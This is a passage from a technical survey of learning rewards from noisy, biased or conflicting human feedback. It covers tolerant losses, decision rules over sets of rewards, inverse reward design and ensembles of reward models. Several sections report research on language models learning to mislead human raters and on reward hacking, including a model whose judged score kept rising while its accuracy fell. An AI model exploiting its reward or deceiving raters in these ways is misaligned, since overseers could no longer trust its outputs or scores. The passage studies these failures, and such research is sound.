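| Log loss that allows for careless answers | 1.15 | 2.30 |
| Vote | 1 | 1 |

With slack or ordinary log loss, one careless click on an easy question can outweigh several honest answers to hard ones. The fourth row assumes that the person answers one question in five at random, so the probability of any answer never falls below 10% and its penalty never exceeds 2.30. Comparing batch cutting with this kind of fit would have been fairer, since both could use the known error rate.

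Batch cutting limits the penalty to one vote, but a reward that fails a single batch is removed permanently. A learner could instead count the votes over all the data and keep every reward whose total is close to the best. One bad batch would then do no lasting harm. Suppose a false reward differs from the true reward on 50 of 100 comparisons, and 20% of answers are wrong. The false reward gets at least as many votes as the true one only if 25 or more of those 50 answers are wrong, and the probability of that is about two in a million. For a false reward that differs on only four comparisons, the probability is 18%, so the learner should keep all rewards within some margin of the best total. The designer has to choose that margin, just as they have to choose $\gamma$.

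Other methods try to filter out false answers before learning. Xie and colleagues object that filters need prior knowledge and extra computation. Filters can also entrench early mistakes. If a filter uses the learner's current reward estimate to judge which answers are false, it may remove an honest answer that would have corrected the estimate.

### Candidate sets without the true label

Partial-label learning has the same difficulty when an annotator leaves the true label out of the candidate set. A tolerant learner allows a small probability that this has happened, instead of ruling out every label outside the set. For example, annotators rate an answer as poor, fair or good by naming two candidates. They leave out the true rating 10% of the time, and otherwise name it with one of the two wrong ratings, chosen at random. From similar answers, the network gives "poor" a 90% probability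 and the other two ratings 5% each, but the annotator names "fair" and "good". After taking the annotator's set into account, the tolerant learner still gives "poor" a probability of about 67%.

A strict learner rules out "poor" and splits the probability evenly between the other two. A learner that allows for omissions compares $0.9\times0.1$ for "poor" with $0.05\times0.45$ for each of the others, and so assigns 67% to "poor" and 17% to each of the others. Its estimate, learned elsewhere, outweighs the annotator's feedback, which is right if the estimate is good and harmful if the answer is unusual.

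Fuchs (2026) writes in *Accurate and Robust Weakly Supervised Learning with Candidate Labels* that robustness has received relatively little attention in this field. One of the thesis's methods cleans candidate sets with conformal prediction, which can remove distractors but can't restore a label the annotator never listed. Another method keeps a region of plausible weights for the candidate labels instead of a single estimate, and uses it to refuse predictions when the evidence is too uncertain. Fuchs suggests sending the refused cases back to people, who could then supply a missing label.

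### Mistakes that everyone makes

All these repairs assume that wrong answers are scattered and that correct ones outnumber them. When people consistently make the same mistake, collecting more votes only adds support for it.

In the robot and rug example, the person dislikes having the rug walked on, but a chair blocks the way round it, so they show the robot a path across. If the robot doesn't know about the chair, it infers that crossing the rug is at least as good as going round it. Ten such demonstrations produce the same false constraint ten times. The true reward satisfies none of these constraints, and any tolerance that would keep it would also keep every other reward. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied this kind of error in 2021 and called it *choice set misspecification*, because the learner is wrong about which options the person had.

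Raters can also be misled, so a language model trained on their approval might learn to write wrong answers that look right. One paper reported this effect in two settings. *Is the evidence in language models learn to mislead humans*, a critique on LessWrong, investigates one of them and attributes all the cheating seen in simulation to flaws in the setup. It argues that the reported effects are probably much inflated, though it didn't repeat the experiments with people. It accepts that the risk is plausible, especially for future models.

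When deception is limited, a tolerance can keep the true reward from being ruled out, but the learner may still choose a different one. Suppose raters are always wrong about medical answers, which make up 20% of questions, and always right about the rest. With $\gamma=0.3$ and two medical questions in each batch of ten, the true reward survives. But a reward that copies the raters' mistake fits all the feedback, so a learner that prefers the best fit will choose it instead.

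Choosing informative questions saves a lot of effort when errors are random, but here it makes the problem worse by leading the learner to the questions that people get wrong. Once the learner has settled everything else, the remaining rewards differ mainly on medical questions, so it mostly asks those. As soon as four questions in a batch of ten are medical, the true reward fails and the learner discards it.

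Fixing this problem requires information from outside the answers, such as someone mentioning the chair in the robot example. A designer can check some answers against known facts, give raters more time or better tools, or show them the consequences of a choice before they judge it. If the designer can identify the bias, the learner can include it in its model of how people answer.

### When people want different things

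Combining two people's feedback can leave an empty set even when both answer correctly. In the accuracy and clarity example, Ana's true direction is 20° and Ben's is 60°. Ana says that a point of accuracy is worth more than a point of clarity, and that two points of clarity are not worth more than one of accuracy. Ben gives the opposite answer to both questions. Ana's answers leave the directions from 0° to 26.6°, and Ben's leave those from 45° to 90°. Each range contains that person's true direction, but the ranges don't overlap.

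If a learner pools the answers without recording who gave them, disagreements between people look like contradictions, and the repairs above would treat them as errors. If seven in ten people are like Ana and three in ten like Ben, a batch with $\gamma=0.3$ keeps Ana's reward and discards Ben's. The guarantee still holds in a sense, but only with the majority's reward taken as the "true reward".

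Bradley-Terry doesn't find a sensible compromise either. Fitting these two questions means solving

$$w_1-w_2=\log\frac{0.7}{0.3},\qquad -w_1+2w_2=-\log\frac{0.7}{0.3}$$

which gives $w_1\approx0.85$ and $w_2=0$. The fit makes clarity worthless, although Ana and Ben both value it. Adding a question on which they both favour clarity would raise its weight, so the result depends on the mix of questions as well as on the people.

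Which answer ranks first can also depend on which other answers are in the data. Suppose 55% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B and to C. But if every pair appears equally often, Bradley-Terry ranks the answers by their total share of wins, and B comes first because everyone prefers it to C. Without C, A would come first. Following the majority on each pair avoids this, but it doesn't always produce a ranking. If a third of people rank the answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No reward satisfies all three majorities, even though each person's ranking is consistent.

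The usual agreement figures can't be used to tell whether raters make mistakes or sincerely disagree. OpenAI reported in 2022 that its labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. That rate would result if each question had one right answer and every labeller got it wrong about 16% of the time, but also if nobody made mistakes and about 16% of people sincerely held the minority view on each question. Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers agreed only about 63% of the time, which corresponds to an error rate or a minority share of about 25%.

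Asking the same people again would help show whether they disagree because of random slips or different values. If the cause is random slips, they will contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other. If they hold different values, each person will repeat their own answer. The learner can then keep a separate set of rewards consistent with each person's feedback, or one for each group of people whose sets overlap. But stable disagreement doesn't prove that people hold different values, since they may want the same thing and disagree about the facts.

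Records of who gave each answer can matter even when the answers don't conflict. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar list differences between people among the persistent problems of reward models, along with *confounding*, where something about the users distorts what the model learns. For instance, experienced programmers may ask most of the questions about code and also prefer short answers. A reward model could then learn that questions about code call for short answers, and a beginner who needs a full explanation would get a short one.

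People with unusual needs lose most when a single reward serves everyone. In *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe a preference as a direction, like the angles for Ana and Ben. They argue that training data often reflects dominant, average preferences, so language models serve common requests better than individual needs. Ben may get worse answers than Ana just because fewer people share his direction, and collecting more answers from the same population won't change that.

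## Choosing and acting when several rewards remain

A system still has to act when feedback leaves a set of possible rewards instead of one. If one action is best under every remaining reward, the system can take it. Otherwise, it needs another rule for choosing an action, and that rule reintroduces assumptions the system avoided by keeping a set.

### Two rewards and three actions

Suppose two rewards remain and the system must pick one of three actions:

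| Action | First reward | Second reward | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| y | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| z | 8 | 1 | 4.5 | 1 | 2 |

The *average reward* rule picks the action with the highest mean, which is x. The *best worst case* rule, or maximin, picks the action whose lowest value is highest, which is y. *Smallest maximum regret*, or minimax regret, compares each action with the best one under the same reward. Action y is 7 points behind x under the first reward, and x is 3 points behind y under the second. Action z is never more than 2 points behind, so this rule picks z. The fourth rule is to *ask again* and take x or y depending on the answer.

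The average rule needs a probability for each reward. It picks x if the first reward's probability is above 1/3, y if it is below 2/7, and z if it is in between. Feedback that only eliminates rewards doesn't provide these probabilities.

The other two rules need no probabilities, but all three depend on how the designer scales the rewards. Multiplying the second reward by four doesn't change its ranking of the actions, but it changes the average rule's choice from x to y, the worst-case rule's from y to z, and the regret rule's from z to y.

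The worst-case rule also depends on where each reward has its zero. If we add 10 points to every action under the second reward, the worst-case rule picks x, but the other two rules make the same choices as before. If the set still contains a reward that gives zero to everything, all three actions have a worst case of zero and the worst-case rule can't choose among them. Such a reward doesn't affect the regret rule's choice, because every action has zero regret under it.

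Regret has its own weakness, because it depends on which other options are available. Suppose a fourth action becomes available, worth 0 under the first reward and 10 under the second. The largest regrets of x, y and z are now 10, 7 and 9, so the rule switches from z to y, even though the values of y and z haven't changed.

### A game against the least favourable reward

In 2007, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, solved the problem of the zero point by measuring everything relative to an expert. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. The learner picks a policy $\pi$, and an opponent picks the weights $w$ that make it look worst next to the expert:

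$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{w}\ \big(w\cdot\mu(\pi)-w\cdot\mu_E\big)$$

Here $\mu(\pi)$ lists the expected total of each feature under the policy, and $\mu_E$ lists the expert's totals. The opponent does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the policy compares worst, so the learner looks for the policy whose smallest lead over the expert on any feature is as large as possible. Copying the expert gives a lead of zero on every feature, so the best policy can't do worse than the expert under any allowed weights. The demonstrations only set the standard the learner has to meet, without ruling out any weights.

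The algorithm starts with equal weights and repeats two steps. It finds the best policy for the current weights, then lowers each feature's weight according to how well that policy did on the feature compared with the expert. Features on which the policy did worse than the expert therefore count for more in the next round. At the end, the learner picks one round at random and follows its policy. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so going from 10 features to 1,000 triples it.

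Syed and Schapire tested this in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove fast and had 1.1 collisions per second, while the learner drove just as fast and had 0.5. Another expert drove slowly and tried to hit things, with 2.23 collisions and 8 trips off the road per second. The learner drove at medium speed and never collided or left the road. An older method, which matches the expert's feature totals, reproduced both experts' faults.

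The improvement came from knowing the sign of each feature, for example that collisions are never good. A designer who doesn't know whether speed is good can include both speed and its negative as features. But then any policy faster than the expert scores lower than the expert on negative speed, and any slower policy scores lower on speed. If every feature has its negative in the list, the learner can only copy the expert.

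Joshi and colleagues use a weighted vote that resembles this method, and they note that this method would also work for answering questions. Even with a perfect demonstrator, its guarantee would require a number of demonstrations that grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $1/\varepsilon$ for their weighted vote.

### Lava and gold

Even when a designer writes a reward by hand, other rewards remain possible. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, given the situations the designer had in mind. Its example is a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer tests the reward on maps of dirt and grass, but the robot later encounters lava.

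They assume that a designer with true weights $w$ tends to write a reward that produces good behaviour in training:

$$P(\text{written reward}\mid w)\ \propto\ \exp\big(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\varphi\big)$$

where $\tilde\varphi$ holds the average feature totals of the behaviour that the written reward produces on the training maps, and $\beta$ is the designer's reliability. Those maps have no lava, so the lava total is zero and the weight on lava drops out of the formula. The robot's beliefs about that weight stay as they were at the start, whatever number the designer wrote for lava.

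The robot then samples reward weights from its beliefs and picks the path whose lowest reward across the sample is highest. Some of the sampled weights penalize lava heavily, so the robot goes around it. In simulations with lava on 5% of the map, this robot avoided lava far more reliably than one that took the written reward literally. Both did much worse when their features came from a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and targets, because such a classifier can mistake lava for a target.

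Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the worst-case rule worked better when the worst weights were chosen separately at each step than when they were chosen once for the whole path. Choosing separately only requires that each type of bad terrain look bad under some weights in the sample, while choosing once requires a single set of weights that makes all of them look bad.

The method also needs a zero point for reward. One option is to give the starting position a reward of zero under all weights, so that the robot stays put when it is very unsure. Another is to give the average behaviour from training a reward of zero, so that the robot falls back on familiar behaviour. The second option worked best in the tests, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps.

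The robot would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason that it avoids lava, since some of the sampled weights make gold terrible too. The main drawback of the worst-case rule is that a learner treats more of the world as dangerous when it knows less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer further questions will be key to solving this.

### Computing the smallest maximum regret

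The regret rule is less timid, because it also counts what the system loses by staying away from the gold. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, apply it to whole policies. With $d$ for a policy's occupancy measure and $R$ for the set of remaining rewards, the rule is

$$\min_{d}\ \max_{r\in R}\ \Big(\max_{d'}\ r\cdot d'-r\cdot d\Big)$$

If the result is 2, no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than 2 points under any reward in the set, a guarantee the worst-case rule doesn't provide.

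There are usually infinitely many rewards, so the method builds a short list of them. In the example with x, y and z, it might start with only the first reward and pick x, which has no regret under that reward. It then searches the whole set for the reward under which x has the most regret. This is the second reward, where x has a regret of 3, so the method adds it to the list. With both rewards on the list, it picks z, which has a maximum regret of 2. The next search finds no reward under which z has a regret above 2, so the method stops.

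The search takes the most computation because it has to choose a reward and a rival policy together. Regan and Boutilier could do it exactly only for small problems. A faster approximation had an average error well below 10%, and the error didn't grow with problem size.

### The average of all the rewards that fit

The policy with the highest average value over a set of rewards is also the best policy for a single reward, the set's average, because a policy's value is linear in the reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, derive this average, or *centroid*, for the feasible reward set.

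Anyone choosing among the remaining rewards first has to decide how to weight them. The usual choice is to treat all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, but this favours some behaviours over others. In the hall and kitchen example, if a very patient person's rewards are drawn this way, settling in the kitchen is best in 35% of draws, settling in the hall in 35%, and walking back and forth in 29%. Staying in whichever room they started in is almost never best. Lazzati and Metelli instead limit how much each state can be worth and how much worse each action can be than the best one. With suitable limits, all four behaviours are equally likely to be best. The limits depend on the environment, though, so a weighting that treats the behaviours equally in one environment may not do so in another.

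For an expert who never errs, the centroid is then 1 for the expert's action in each state the expert visited and 0 for the other actions in those states. For one common model of noisy experts, its value for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes that action.

If the model of the expert is right, a policy that is best for the centroid is also best for the true reward in the original environment, but it may not be in a new one. With the centroid for an expert who never errs, a robot would walk into the locked kitchen door forever, just as it would with the shaped reward. When Lazzati and Metelli ran simulations in which the arrow actions moved the agent the opposite way, the agent still tried to repeat the expert's actions wherever the expert had been.

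So the average rule and Syed and Schapire's game both result in imitating the expert when the designer adds no knowledge of their own. That is a sensible default, but a learner could copy the expert without inferring any rewards.

### Language models and several judges

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that optimising a language model against a learned reward moves it towards answers that were rare or absent in the data. Good predictions on the original data don't guarantee good behaviour on those answers. A system that searches hard enough for high scores will find answers that the reward overrates, which is one form of *reward hacking*.

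If the true reward is in the set, the worst-case rule prevents this, because an answer's lowest score can't exceed its true reward, however hard the system searches. An answer's average score can, as with x, which has an average of 5 but may be worth 0. Developers of language models, however, use only an *ensemble* of a few reward models. The true reward is almost certainly not one of them, so the worst-case rule no longer guarantees this protection.

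Developers combine the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. An imaginary adversary may shift probability towards the models that give an answer low scores, but pays more the further it moves from the original probabilities. With $n$ equally likely models that give scores $r_i$, the answer's score becomes

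$$-\tau\,\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-r_i/\tau}\Big)$$

where $\tau$ is the price the adversary pays. A very high price gives the mean, and a price close to zero gives the lowest score. Applied to the two rewards in the first table, the formula can produce all three choices:

| $\tau$ | x | y | z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 3 | 1.7 | y |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3 | 3.4 | z |
| 20 | 4.4 | 3 | 4.2 | x |

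The penalty for disagreement, the variance divided by $2\tau$, is an approximation. It is exact if the scores are normally distributed, but otherwise it can be far too large. At $\tau=1$, it lowers x's score to −7.5, although neither reward gives x a score below zero.

The worst-case rule can also be used in direct preference optimisation. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains several language models, derives a reward from each and uses the lowest.

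None of these rules helps when all the models make the same mistake. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how quickly shared errors limit the benefit of averaging. If each of $J$ judges has errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between judges is $\rho$, the mean score has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

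If the correlation between judges is 0.5, four judges are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and adding more judges can never raise that number above two. In the paper's tests with real reward models, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

Disagreement between judges can't reveal an error they all share. If every judge overrates long answers by the same amount, their scores are the same as if long answers really were better. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence, as it does when all raters share a mistake.

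Afrin and Shihab also measured how well different rules choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems. A small language model that was right only about 3% of the time wrote the answers, and five judges scored them. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for 44 of the problems. Choosing by the best single judge's score gave a correct answer for 9 problems, and choosing by the mean of all five scores gave 12. The lowest score and the penalised mean each gave 13, a difference too small for this test to support preferring these cautious rules to the plain mean. Using five judges instead of one helped by about 3 percentage points on average.

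Choosing among 32 answers is weaker optimisation than training. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter language model on similar problems. The reward was the average confidence of four judges, including the model itself, that its solution was right. Accuracy rose at first, then fell with more training while the average score kept rising. Averaging made the reward smoother but didn't stop the model from exploiting it.

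### Questions that change the decision

Asking people again avoids the choice between rules, but only if the answer could change what the system does. In the first example, suppose the two rewards are equally likely and one question would reveal which is true. The system would then get 10 or 3, an average of 6.5, compared with 5 from taking x without asking. The question is therefore worth asking if the penalty for asking is less than 1.5 points. If people answer wrongly more than 30% of the time, a system that trusts the answer does worse than one that doesn't ask.

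The question that shrinks the set of remaining rewards the most may not be the most useful one for making a decision. The four comparisons of accuracy and clarity left directions from 26.6° to 45°. If the system has to decide whether to give up nine points of clarity to gain five of accuracy, the trade is worthwhile only if the direction is below 29.1°. Asking about the trade directly gives 0.57 bits on average, while a question that halves the range gives one bit. But the direct question always settles the decision, while the halving question settles it only half of the time.

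Regan and Boutilier choose questions in a similar way. Each question asks whether the reward for some action in some state is above a given number, which the designer can also phrase as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. To choose a question, they take the policy with the smallest maximum regret and the rival policy that beats it by the most. They multiply the uncertainty about each reward by how often either policy collects it, then ask about the reward with the largest result. They don't ask about rewards that neither policy collects.

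Regan and Boutilier tested this on random problems with 50 unknown rewards each. The maximum regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, so the system had provably found the best policy even though 67.8% of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained. A rule that always asked about the most uncertain reward left only 15.6% of the uncertainty but reduced regret more slowly. In a larger problem about dividing computing resources between servers, the regret-based questions covered 12% of the 900 unknown rewards. Questions based on the worst-case rule covered 68% and led to worse policies. The simulated users never made mistakes, and Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers for later work.

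A related method keeps a probability distribution over rewards, so it can allow for errors. It searches for two plausible rewards where the best behaviour for each does badly under the other, and the person then compares those two behaviours. In the first example, these would be x and y. The method must find the best behaviour for every reward it checks, which is often too slow.

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) avoid that step in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*. The designer chooses a measure of how similar two rewards are in practice, such as whether they rank a sample of behaviours in the same order. The learner then asks the question that it expects will make two rewards drawn at random from its updated beliefs most similar, on average. Once all plausible rewards rank the sample in the same order, further questions add nothing, even if the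 rewards' weights still differ.

The sample can come from the setting where the system will work instead of the one where people answer questions. This is useful when, for example, people judge a simulated robot but the reward is for a real one. When the reward had to carry over to a new setting, the method did up to 85% better than maximising information about the weights, in tests that included a simulated assistive robot and a language task.

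Questions chosen to settle one decision leave the learner uncertain about others. If the task changes, rewards it never asked about may matter. A system that has kept the whole set of rewards consistent with the feedback can recalculate its maximum regret for the new task and determine whether it needs to ask more questions.
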